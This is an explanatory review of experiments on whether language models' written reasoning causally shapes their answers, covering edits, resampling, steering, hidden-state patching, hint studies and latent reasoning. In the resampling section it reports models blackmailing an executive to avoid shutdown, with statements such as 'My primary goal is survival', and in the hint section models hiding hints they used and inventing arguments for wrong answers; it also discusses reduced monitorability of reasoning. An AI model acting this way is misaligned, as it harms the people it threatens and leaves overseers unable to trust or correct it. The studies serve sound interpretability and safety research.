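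They also had Qwen3-14B read text by another model, OLMo3-7B-Think. As they averaged over more of this text, the score first rose and then fell, whereas with Qwen's own text it kept rising. In one case OLMo had placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Canada, and Wang and colleagues suspect that such conflicts with Qwen's knowledge caused the decline. Reading another model's text can't fully explain it, because OLMo's states scored higher on Qwen's text than on OLMo's own.

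### Changing one number in a calculation

Arithmetic allows more exact predictions because the effect of changing a number can be calculated. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply numbers by writing out every digit and carry. They then changed one number in its working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

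To multiply 8493 by 7, the model works from right to left:

| Step | Original | After changing the first carry from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 21: digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry **4** |
| 9 × 7 + carry | 65: digit 5, carry 6 | 67: digit **7**, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 + carry | 34: digit 4, carry 3 | 34: digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 + carry | 59 | 59 |
| Result | 59,451 | 59,4**7**1 |

The model wrote 59,471, which is wrong as a product but correct given the altered carry. The carry belongs to the tens column, so raising it by 2 adds 20. If this is the first part of 8493 × 8877, the final answer should also rise by 20, from 75,392,361 to 75,392,381.

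The edit didn't always change the result. While multiplying 7967 by 1000, the model used an altered carry when computing the next digit, but then wrote the unaltered product. It had apparently learned that multiplying by 1 only requires copying the number. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason for failure in multiplication.

A model can also follow an edit correctly and still give the same final answer. In Zhu and colleagues' other task, the model finds the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum, moving only right or down, and writes the best sum for each cell. In one grid, the top row is 15, 5, 59, 62, 22, so the first sums are 15, 20, 79, 141 and 163. Changing the 20 to 24 should change the next three sums to 83, 145 and 167. But the best path starts down the left side, so the final answer should still be 498. Someone who checked only whether the answer changed would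 wrongly conclude that the model ignored the edit. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by simulating the altered calculation and checking whether the model's output matches.

Kang and colleagues found a much weaker effect in GPT-OSS-20B's written sums, probably because the models and tasks differ. GPT-OSS-20B can add three-digit numbers without writing out the steps, so it has another way to get the right result. The small model could barely multiply three-digit numbers without written steps, and it had learned from up to 90,000 error-free examples for each problem size, so checking its carries would not have helped it during training. In ordinary reasoning, an altered number may therefore have less influence than the comparison with program variables suggests.

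The words around the numbers hardly mattered in the small model, which performed about as well when the researchers trained it on working that contained only numbers and symbols. Replacing the digits and carry of each step with a single vector left accuracy almost unchanged on multiplication but lowered accuracy by 9% on some of the larger grids.

### Steps that barely affect the answer

Most reasoning doesn't come with such an exact prediction, but an investigator can still measure how much each step affects the model's confidence. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* does this with a "True-Thinking Score". After a step, the researchers force an answer and record the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full reasoning. They then repeat this with the numbers in the step slightly changed. They make the same comparison again after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps.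 The score is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right).$$

Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.70 to 0.20 when they are altered. The effects are 0.01 and 0.50, so the score is their average, 0.255. The first test alone would have made the step look useless, because the earlier steps already supported the answer.

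The study calls a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Influential steps were rare. In a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to harder competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning preserved most of its accuracy, which supports the claim that many steps have little influence on the answer.

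The evidence still doesn't justify calling a step "decorative", because forcing an answer right after the step can't measure how the step influences later writing. Making small changes to numbers also can't test a sentence that has no numbers, such as "let me try another method".

The researchers then steered the model's state at the tokens of a single step. They computed the steering vector by subtracting the average state of low-scoring steps from the average state of high-scoring steps. In the first test, the model had answered correctly despite an altered step. Adding the vector at that step's tokens should make the model use the error and answer incorrectly. In the second test, the altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, so subtracting the vector should restore the right one.

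| Share of answers that flipped | Made to use the step | Same, random vector | Made to ignore the step | Same, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, AMC problems** | 55.0% | 4.0% | 55.7% | 26.9% |
| **Llama, AMC problems** | 17.6% | 3.5% | 35.3% | 20.6% |
| **Nemotron, AIME problems** | 39.0% | 6.5% | 91.2% | 76.5% |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The evidence that the vectors can make a model use a step is strong in Qwen, where random vectors had almost no effect. Making a model ignore a step seems to need little precision, because a random disturbance at the step's tokens often worked too. All the figures are somewhat too high because they come from whichever layer had the largest effect.

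Adding the vector increased attention to the step by an average of 193%, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32%. So how strongly later computation uses a step depends on the internal state at its words as well as on the words themselves. Text edits alone or steering alone would not reveal this form of mutual influence.

### Resampling a sentence

Resampling lets the model continue reasoning after the change, so it measures influence that forced answers miss. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They chose 10 hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

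For each sentence $S$, they ran the model 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, the model wrote a new sentence $T$ in its place. Some of these new sentences had nearly the same meaning as the old one, so the researchers kept only runs in which $T$ was clearly different, as judged by a model that converts sentences into vectors. They then compared the final answers:

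$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right].$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of answers with the original sentence, and $p(A')$ is the distribution with a different one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If 80% of runs are correct with the original sentence and 30% with the different one, and only one wrong answer is possible, the importance is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 0.58$. Estimates of two identical distributions, each from 100 runs, would still give a divergence of about 0.01 on average, so very small values are weak evidence that a single sentence matters.

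One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the correct answer is 19. The model at first headed for 5 × 4 = 20, but in sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so it needs 19 binary digits. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer fell over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answers did not show this rise, because at that point the model had only decided on a method and still had to do the calculation.

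The same contrast held across the 20 solutions. Calculations had the largest effect when the model was forced to answer, but plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations under resampling. Both results can be right because the calculation supplies the answer, but a model that has already chosen a plan would usually do the same calculation again if that step were resampled.

Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks rather than calculations. Sentences that got more of this attention tended to have more influence on later text in the resampling test, though the average correlation was only 0.22 and a sentence's position may account for part of it.

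### Sentences the model would not have written

An inserted sentence may have little effect because it doesn't fit. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They compared the two kinds of edit in a fictional scenario in which an AI system at a company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

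Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from another model or a different run of the same model, had little effect on the blackmail rate. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

The immediate effects were much more similar. Off-policy sentences changed the model's plan within the next 128 characters in 62 to 65% of cases, compared with 67% for resampled sentences. So the model initially responded to most off-policy sentences, and their influence must have faded later.

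The content of the sentences may explain part of the difference. A typical handwritten sentence was "But wait, is this really the right approach?", which would fit almost anywhere. One of the resampled sentences was "However, that's speculative", written directly after a speculative idea. That objection is specific, so it might have had more effect even if a person had written it.

Mathematics is a partial exception. In that domain, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in 65% of cases, compared with 55% for resampled sentences, which the model also ignored more often. The researchers suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

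The model may also repeat a removed idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling wherever a similar sentence reappeared, and counted how many attempts it took to remove the idea completely. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four attempts. In runs where they never returned, the model's behaviour was almost the same. This suggests that the stated motive had little influence on the decision, although the model could have had a similar motive that it didn't write down.

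Plans scored as the most influential sentences on the same measure, partly because it selects runs by what the model wrote later. This can make a sentence look more important than it was. For example, if the removed sentence is a plan to threaten the executive, the runs in which nothing similar ever appears are mostly runs without blackmail.

Influence can also be spread over many sentences. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hint favouring a wrong answer and took reasoning it then wrote that didn't mention the hint. They gave longer and longer parts of this reasoning to the same model without the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Across the whole collection, reasoning written with the hint contained "Wait" 30% less often than reasoning written without it, so the hint seems to have made the model reconsider less.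 Editing one sentence at a time would largely miss such an effect.

### Choosing an edit and checking it

1. Work out what the edit implies for the later steps and for the answer, including where nothing should change.
2. Resample from successive sentences and choose a point where the answer is still open. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where over 98% of runs gave the same answer.
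3. Have the model write many alternatives to the chosen sentence and keep those with the intended meaning. Read them as well, because automatic similarity scores can miss a "not".
4. If the model never writes anything suitable, write the sentence by hand and compare its probability with that of the model's own sentences at the same point.
5. Delete everything after the edit and let the model continue at least 100 times. Do the same with the original sentence and with a paraphrase of it.
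6. Count separately how often the model follows the edit, corrects it, ignores it or returns to the old idea.
7. To compare internal states, put the same short neutral phrase after both versions and apply the probe to that phrase. Otherwise the probe may only be detecting that the later words differ.

In step 4, averaging over the whole sentence can hide a single very unlikely token. If the model gives 19 tokens in a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.9 and the altered digit a probability of 0.0001, the geometric mean is still 0.57. The lowest token probability is therefore more informative. Most planted arithmetic errors will fail this check. They can still show how a model handles an unlikely error, but they may understate how much it relies on the numbers it writes itself.

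Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences were still less effective than resampled ones, so a high probability isn't enough to make a sentence effective.

Asking the model whether someone has altered its reasoning is a poor substitute for these checks. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent reasoning models have only a slight ability to detect such changes and struggle to identify what changed. The models were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own. A model can correct a wrong number or drop an odd sentence without being able to report that someone edited the text, so failing to report an edit doesn't mean the model treated it as its own writing.

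## Separating what passes through the words from what bypasses them

Steering a model's internal state also changes the text it writes, because the two influence each other, and editing the text changes the state. If a model that leans towards "yes" early on finally answers "yes", neither experiment shows whether the leaning affected the answer through the written words or bypassed them through the cache. To separate the two routes, an investigator can combine the state from one run with the text from another.

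### The crossed experiment

1. Choose questions on which the model can end up with either answer. Steer it towards "yes" at the prompt positions only, and stop before the first token of reasoning. Leave a second set of runs unsteered.
2. Sample about 100 reasoning texts per question in each condition and cut them off before they state the answer.
3. Force every text back in under both conditions, and record the probability that the model then answers "yes".
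4. Average the results in each of the four combinations and read off the direct and text-mediated effects, using the formulas given earlier.
5. Repeat with random vectors of the same length.

The steering has to stop before the answer so that it can't directly affect the answer words. Where the text is cut also matters. If the text already contains "so it must be yes", the model only has to copy the answer, and the text will seem to account for nearly all of the effect. It's worth repeating the experiment with cuts at several points.

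If the vector is added after layer 15, the model computes altered keys and values for the prompt in layers 16 and above, and every later position can attend to them. The model's states at the words of the forced text also shift a little. The direct effect includes both influences, because "direct" only means that the words stay the same.

### How the steering gets lost

An experimenter can remove the steering by pasting the steered run's text after the prompt and running the ordinary model on the result. The model computes a fresh cache from the tokens alone, so the earlier steering can affect what follows only through the text.

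With the invented numbers from the earlier table, this error would look like a clean result:

| | Text from the yes-run | Text from the no-run |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes-leaning state, steering kept** | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| **Yes-leaning state, steering lost** | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **Unsteered state** | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The direct effect drops from 0.25 to exactly zero, and the experimenter concludes that everything passes through the words.

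The experimenter can easily avoid this either by adding the vector again, at the same layer and positions, whenever the model rereads the prompt, or by saving the cache of the steered prompt and having the model process only the forced text on top of it. To check that either method worked, they can force the steered runs' own texts back in. The probability of "yes" should match the original 0.90, and a result of 0.70 means the steering has disappeared.

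The opposite error is also possible. Some model-serving software saves time by reusing the cache for prompts it has already processed, and it matches prompts by their tokens. An unsteered run can therefore reuse the cache from a steered run on the same prompt.

Transplanting the whole cache of the reasoning from one run into another doesn't separate the routes, because the states at the reasoning positions depend on the words there. Nikolaou and colleagues rebuilt exact texts from such states, so a transplanted cache also brings in the other run's text. A swap is informative only if both caches come from the same reasoning text. The experimenter can force one text under both leanings, then exchange the cache at only the prompt positions or only the reasoning positions to find out which positions pass the leaning to the answer.

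Researchers without access to the internal state can put the leaning into the prompt as words, and the model restores it automatically when it rereads them. *Making Reasoning Matter*, by Debjit Paul and colleagues, brought this kind of mediation analysis to written reasoning in 2024 by varying the question and the reasoning separately. GPT-4 changed its answer only about 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. The method works on closed models, but it can't isolate a particular representation because a new question changes the whole internal state at once.

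### Moving a reasoning state into a run without reasoning

A related experiment copies a single hidden state from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other forbade steps and asked only for the final number. The researchers took the hidden state at one reasoning token and one layer, replaced the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt with it, and let the model continue.

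Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch made the direct run give the right answer. Llama's written reasoning had gone wrong on about 200 problems, and at least one patch worked for all but six of them. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the solution is often present in the states even when the written reasoning is wrong.

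That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A typical solution has about 180 tokens, and the researchers patched about 16 layers, so they made nearly 3,000 attempts per problem. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one success would be almost certain. The share of patches that worked is more informative. It was about a quarter overall, but for problems with wrong reasoning the median was only 8.1%.

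What the model wrote after a patch suggests how the successes came about. The table gives the share of correct answers in Llama:

| What the patched run wrote | Correct |
|---|---|
| A full worked solution | 62.5% |
| Equations with little prose | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right barely more often than the unpatched model. The patch mostly helped by getting the model to write out steps despite the instruction. Much of its effect therefore passed through new words.

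The position of the best patches supports the same conclusion. In Qwen, patches at the last layer worked best, with 35.3% correct. The last layer's vector feeds only into the unembedding, so a patch there can change only the first token the model writes. Because the model always picked the most probable token, the patched run began with the word that came next in the reasoning run. An experimenter could get the same result by typing that word into the model's turn, without changing the state. Typing in the word would also be a useful control for patches at other layers.

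States from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked better than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0% in Llama), although the model has worked out less that early. One would expect this if a patch mainly starts a new attempt. In one problem, five springs each create a jellyfish every second for four hours. Llama's original reasoning multiplied 60 × 60 × 4 and got 144,000, which is ten times too high. A patched run wrote 5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000, which is correct. The state may have held the right product, or the model may just have avoided the slip the second time.

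To test whether the content of the state mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful patches on 100 problems with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% still gave the right answer, so the content matters. They left out patches that had originally failed because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. But readers need that chance rate to judge the 99.5%.

Some evidence suggests that late states carry the answer itself. When a patch produced only an answer, that answer was right in 15.3% of cases if the patch came from the last quarter of the reasoning, compared with 9.1% if it came from the first. When the researchers limited the patched run to fewer than 25 tokens, late states recovered the most problems, though only after a search through 50 or more combinations of position and layer.

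### Directions that contain the answer

A follow-up from November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the patching to 25 tasks, including logic, date and film-recommendation questions. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the reasoning states whose patches gave the right answer ($c^{+}$) and those whose patches did not ($c^{-}$). They then computed

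$$d = c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}$$

and rotated the last state of the direct prompt until it pointed along $d$, once, before the model wrote anything.

| Mean accuracy over 25 tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct prompt** | 46% | 52% |
| **Written reasoning** | 69% | 77% |
| **Rotated towards the question's own $d$** | 85% | 86% |
| **Rotated towards the failed average $c^{-}$** | 9% | 16% |
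| **Rotated towards the task's average $d$** | 46% | 50% |

The rotated runs used about 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 for Llama's written reasoning and 245 for Qwen's. Of the questions that each model got wrong under both prompts, the rotation corrected 64% for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

These numbers are less surprising than they look, because the researchers used the correct answers to build the directions. If the answer to a true/false question is "true", the successful states are those that make the direct run output "true", so their average will tend to point towards that word. Rotating the state in this direction can produce the right answer without the model solving the question. When evaluating Boolean expressions as true or false, Llama wrote only three tokens per question after the rotation.

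The last row of the table fits this explanation. A direction averaged over a whole task gave no gain, even on the questions used to compute it. When the researchers trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy was about the same as with that prompt and no added direction. So the experiment shows that a suitable state exists for most questions, but not that the model could reach it without someone who already knows the answer.

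Arithmetic is more interesting because the answer isn't one of a few fixed words. With the rotation, Llama matched the accuracy it had with written reasoning on GSM8K, using 39 tokens instead of 179. It dropped the prose but still wrote out the calculations, such as "$21 + $50 = $71" on a problem where the direct prompt had led to 121. This suggests that the answer depends much more on the written intermediate results than on the words around them. Zhu and colleagues found the same in their small multiplication model.

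### Patching parts of a state

Moving a whole vector moves everything in it. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tried to move only selected parts, using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They studied two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems.

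In the larger model, copying features from the reasoning condition into the other condition raised the log-probability of the correct answer. With one setting of the autoencoder, copying just two features raised it by more than 3.2. If the logarithm is natural, that multiplies the probability by about 25, though the result may still be small if the original probability was tiny. In the small model, the same procedure did not reliably raise the log-probability and often lowered it.

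This study provides less evidence about written reasoning than its title suggests. The two conditions differed only in whether the prompt contained three worked examples. Chen and colleagues took the layer 2 state at the last input token, before the model had written anything. The copied features can therefore carry the influence of the examples, but not anything the model worked out in its own text.

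Random features from the reasoning condition also often helped more than the features that differed most between the conditions. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many features. Another explanation is that they trained a separate autoencoder for each condition, so feature 17 in one need not mean the same as feature 17 in the other. If they matched features by number, the copying was close to random. In the preprint, they describe a "clear scale threshold" between the two models, but two model sizes are too few to locate a threshold. They more cautiously call it a contrast in the published abstract.

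### Influences that the text doesn't mention

The best-known evidence that something can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning comes from experiments with hints. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or invented metadata that contained an answer. Others were meant to be worrying, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and then giving an answer. The hints were sometimes wrong. The researchers checked that the models had used the hints, then counted how often the reasoning mentioned them.

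| Share of answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| **All types of hint** | 25% | 39% |
| **Hints like the unauthorised access** | 41% | 19% |

The texts that left out the hint were considerably longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. The texts also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

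The researchers then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct results. They expected a model that relied more on its reasoning to reveal more in it. The rate of mentions at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively as training continued.

In a final test, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often it made up an argument for the wrong option. In other cases it reasoned towards the right option and then switched abruptly at the end.

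A rate of 25% for mentions doesn't mean that the other 75% of the influence bypassed the words. If the model writes a long false argument for option C and then picks C, the hint may have worked through that argument. An abrupt switch at the end looks more like a direct effect. Anthropic counted mentions and didn't measure the routes, but the crossed experiment can do so here without any access to the internal state. The hint is part of the prompt, so the experimenter only has to exchange texts between prompts with and without it:

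| | Text written with the hint | Text written without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint in the prompt** | Ordinary hinted run | Direct effect of the hint |
| **No hint in the prompt** | Effect through the words | Ordinary run |

Macar and colleagues' hint experiment gives a result for the lower left cell, where at least part of the hint's influence passed through words that never mentioned it. The upper right cell is harder to interpret. A text written without the hint usually argues for another option, so a model has to go against the text to pick the hinted answer. A small effect in this cell may mean only that the text was persuasive.

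Anthropic notes that the questions were multiple choice, that hints of this kind are not a normal part of an exam, and that the models came from only two developers. It also notes that the models could answer the questions without reasoning, so on harder tasks a model might not be able to leave out what it relied on. The diagnosis experiments by Bürger and colleagues have since made that less likely, because the reasoning there was necessary and still left out influences on the answer. Hint tests also count only the cases in which the model follows the hint. This limit becomes more serious as models change, because a model that mostly ignores hints leaves few cases to count.

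### Answers without informative words

In the hint experiments, the text had content but left something out. Filler tokens are a more extreme case because they have no content. If every run contains the same row of dots, the choice of words can't carry any information, so anything useful the model computes during the dots must reach the answer through the cache.

Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that this can work. They trained small transformers on two artificial problems that the networks could solve after a row of dots, but not when they had to answer at once. One problem is to find out whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Twelve items form 220 triples, and each can be checked independently. Different positions can therefore check different triples at the same time, and the last position collects the results. Dots wouldn't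 help in the same way with a calculation in which every step needs the previous result. The networks learned to use the dots only when the training examples showed in detail how to divide up the work.

Ordinary language models long seemed unable to benefit from filler, and it didn't help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. But Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025) that newer models do benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when meaningless filler came before the answer. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. The gain is much smaller than what written reasoning usually brings, but as far as is publicly known, it required no special training.

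The latest models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and refers to the model's system card for the tests. He gives this as one reason for a change in the team's priorities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use but which has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

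A model that can solve a problem silently may still work through it in text when it has room to write, and its answer may still depend on what it wrote. But because the model can also reach the answer without the text, the text can be wrong or incomplete without making the answer worse. Lindsey also points to a report by OpenAI that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader of the text is less able to catch problems in the model's behaviour. Most of the patching and steering experiments described so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so they probably underestimate how much a current model can compute without relying on its text. The crossed experiment would be a good way to find out by how much.

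### Feeding back vectors instead of words

Some researchers have deliberately removed the words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Shibo Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Coconut, a method in which the model feeds its top-layer vector straight back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. Training begins with ordinary written steps and gradually replaces them with these vectors, often called continuous thoughts. Each step's output still becomes the next step's input, but it is no longer text that a person can read, and it is no longer limited to what a single token can carry.

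These models are a useful comparison because they remove the text but keep the feedback. An experimenter has no words to hold fixed, but can swap the vectors. If the vectors carry intermediate results, swapping in vectors from another question should pull the answer towards that question's answer, much as changing a carry altered the product in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. If the answer stays the same, the vectors serve as little more than dots.

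In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Yuyi Zhang and colleagues used steering to disturb both Coconut's vectors and the tokens of ordinary written reasoning. Disturbing the written tokens changed the model's behaviour considerably, while disturbing the vectors had very little effect. The models also tended to exploit regularities in the test questions, which would let them answer without using the intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors act as placeholders.

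A model may be using its continuous thoughts even if steering them has little effect. Several vectors may carry the same result, so that damaging one does no harm, or a direction that disturbs written reasoning may be the wrong one for continuous thoughts. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a model uses a vector to reason just because it could. Training rewards only the right answer, so if the model can get that from the question alone, training doesn't force it to put anything useful into the vector.

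Feedback vectors can be essential when the task forces the model to use them. They were for the recurrent network that Tirosh and colleagues trained to follow rearrangements of five objects, because no shortcut gives the final order without tracking the steps in between. The two results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the vectors. Words, too, matter most when the model can't reach the answer without them.

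## How much of the internal state can be put into words

When a model solves a problem without writing anything, its intermediate results exist only in its internal state. In Claude Opus 4.5's silent sum, researchers could read the 21 and the 42 from the state as number tokens, so at least part of the state is in a form close to words. If only that part shaped the model's answer, written reasoning could in principle report everything that did. Otherwise, even a model that tried to write down everything would leave something out.

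### How the J-lens reads a state

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the top-layer state at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The researchers averaged this table over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

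$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

In a single text, a representation may affect the output in a way that is peculiar to that text. The average keeps the effects that recur across many texts, so it captures what a state generally disposes the model to say, either now or later. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual rescaling and unembedding:

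$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a middle-layer state, as if every layer used the same coordinates. This works reasonably well in the later layers and poorly in earlier ones. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate results, the J-lens found those results more often than the logit lens.

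Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these vectors can reproduce almost any state, and finding one is uninformative. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of states that can be produced by combining a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a state is the nearest such combination. It typically accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

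The vectors can also be used to exchange one concept for another. Let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ contain the vectors of the present concept and its replacement. The researchers measure how much of each the state contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else alone:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers in $c$. As an invented example, take $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the state $(3.3, 0.4, 7)$. This state contains 3 units of the first concept and 0.5 of the second. After the swap it is $(2.3, 2.4, 7)$, and the third number hasn't changed. A plain dot product would have found 2.3 units of the second concept instead of 0.5, because the two vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap.

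### Naming a concept

In the simplest test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the vectors for soccer and rugby, the model said "Rugby". We would expect this to work, since the researchers built the lens from effects on the model's output.

Other parts of the state also encode the concept, and it is harder to predict whether they could produce the same report. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They took the model's state just before it answered a "Tell me about" prompt for the concept and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, which contained only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder.

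| What the researchers swapped | Replacement reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| **The tokens' J-lens vectors** | 88% |
| **J-space part of the concept vector** | 59% |
| **Remainder of the concept vector** | 5% |

The gap between 59% and 5% is partly due to scaling. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the full vector. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size before swapping, which magnified the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore measures effect per unit of length, and the gap would probably be smaller at the parts' natural sizes.

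In a follow-up test without this problem, the researchers swapped the remainder again but held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values in every layer, so later layers couldn't bring the new concept back into the J-space. The 5% fell to zero, which means even the remainder's small effect had passed through the part the model can put into words.

### Reasoning without writing

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping also worked on words the model was planning to write. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to end the next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so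 the planned ending had also determined the word before it.

On 50 two-step questions like the spider one, swapping the unspoken intermediate produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "ant" vector already contained some "6", so that the swap simply inserted the answer, swapping in "ant" and swapping in "6" should work at the same depth.

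The researchers repeated the two-part split on 90 two-step questions, using probes for the unspoken intermediate result. The J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases and the remainder in 28%. The remainder's effect fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-lens readings fixed. So the remainder matters more for reasoning than for naming, but most of its influence passes through the J-space.

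Swaps work much better for some concepts than others. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for one country, month, animal or number with the vector for another, using prompts about different facts, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never did. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a number doesn't match the vector for the number's token. Seeing a number in the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model calculates with it. For Opus 4.5's silent sum, stronger evidence comes from the separate patching experiments.

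Anthropic also invited outside experts to review the study and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated several experiments with two collaborators on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named. The tests across languages also worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed.

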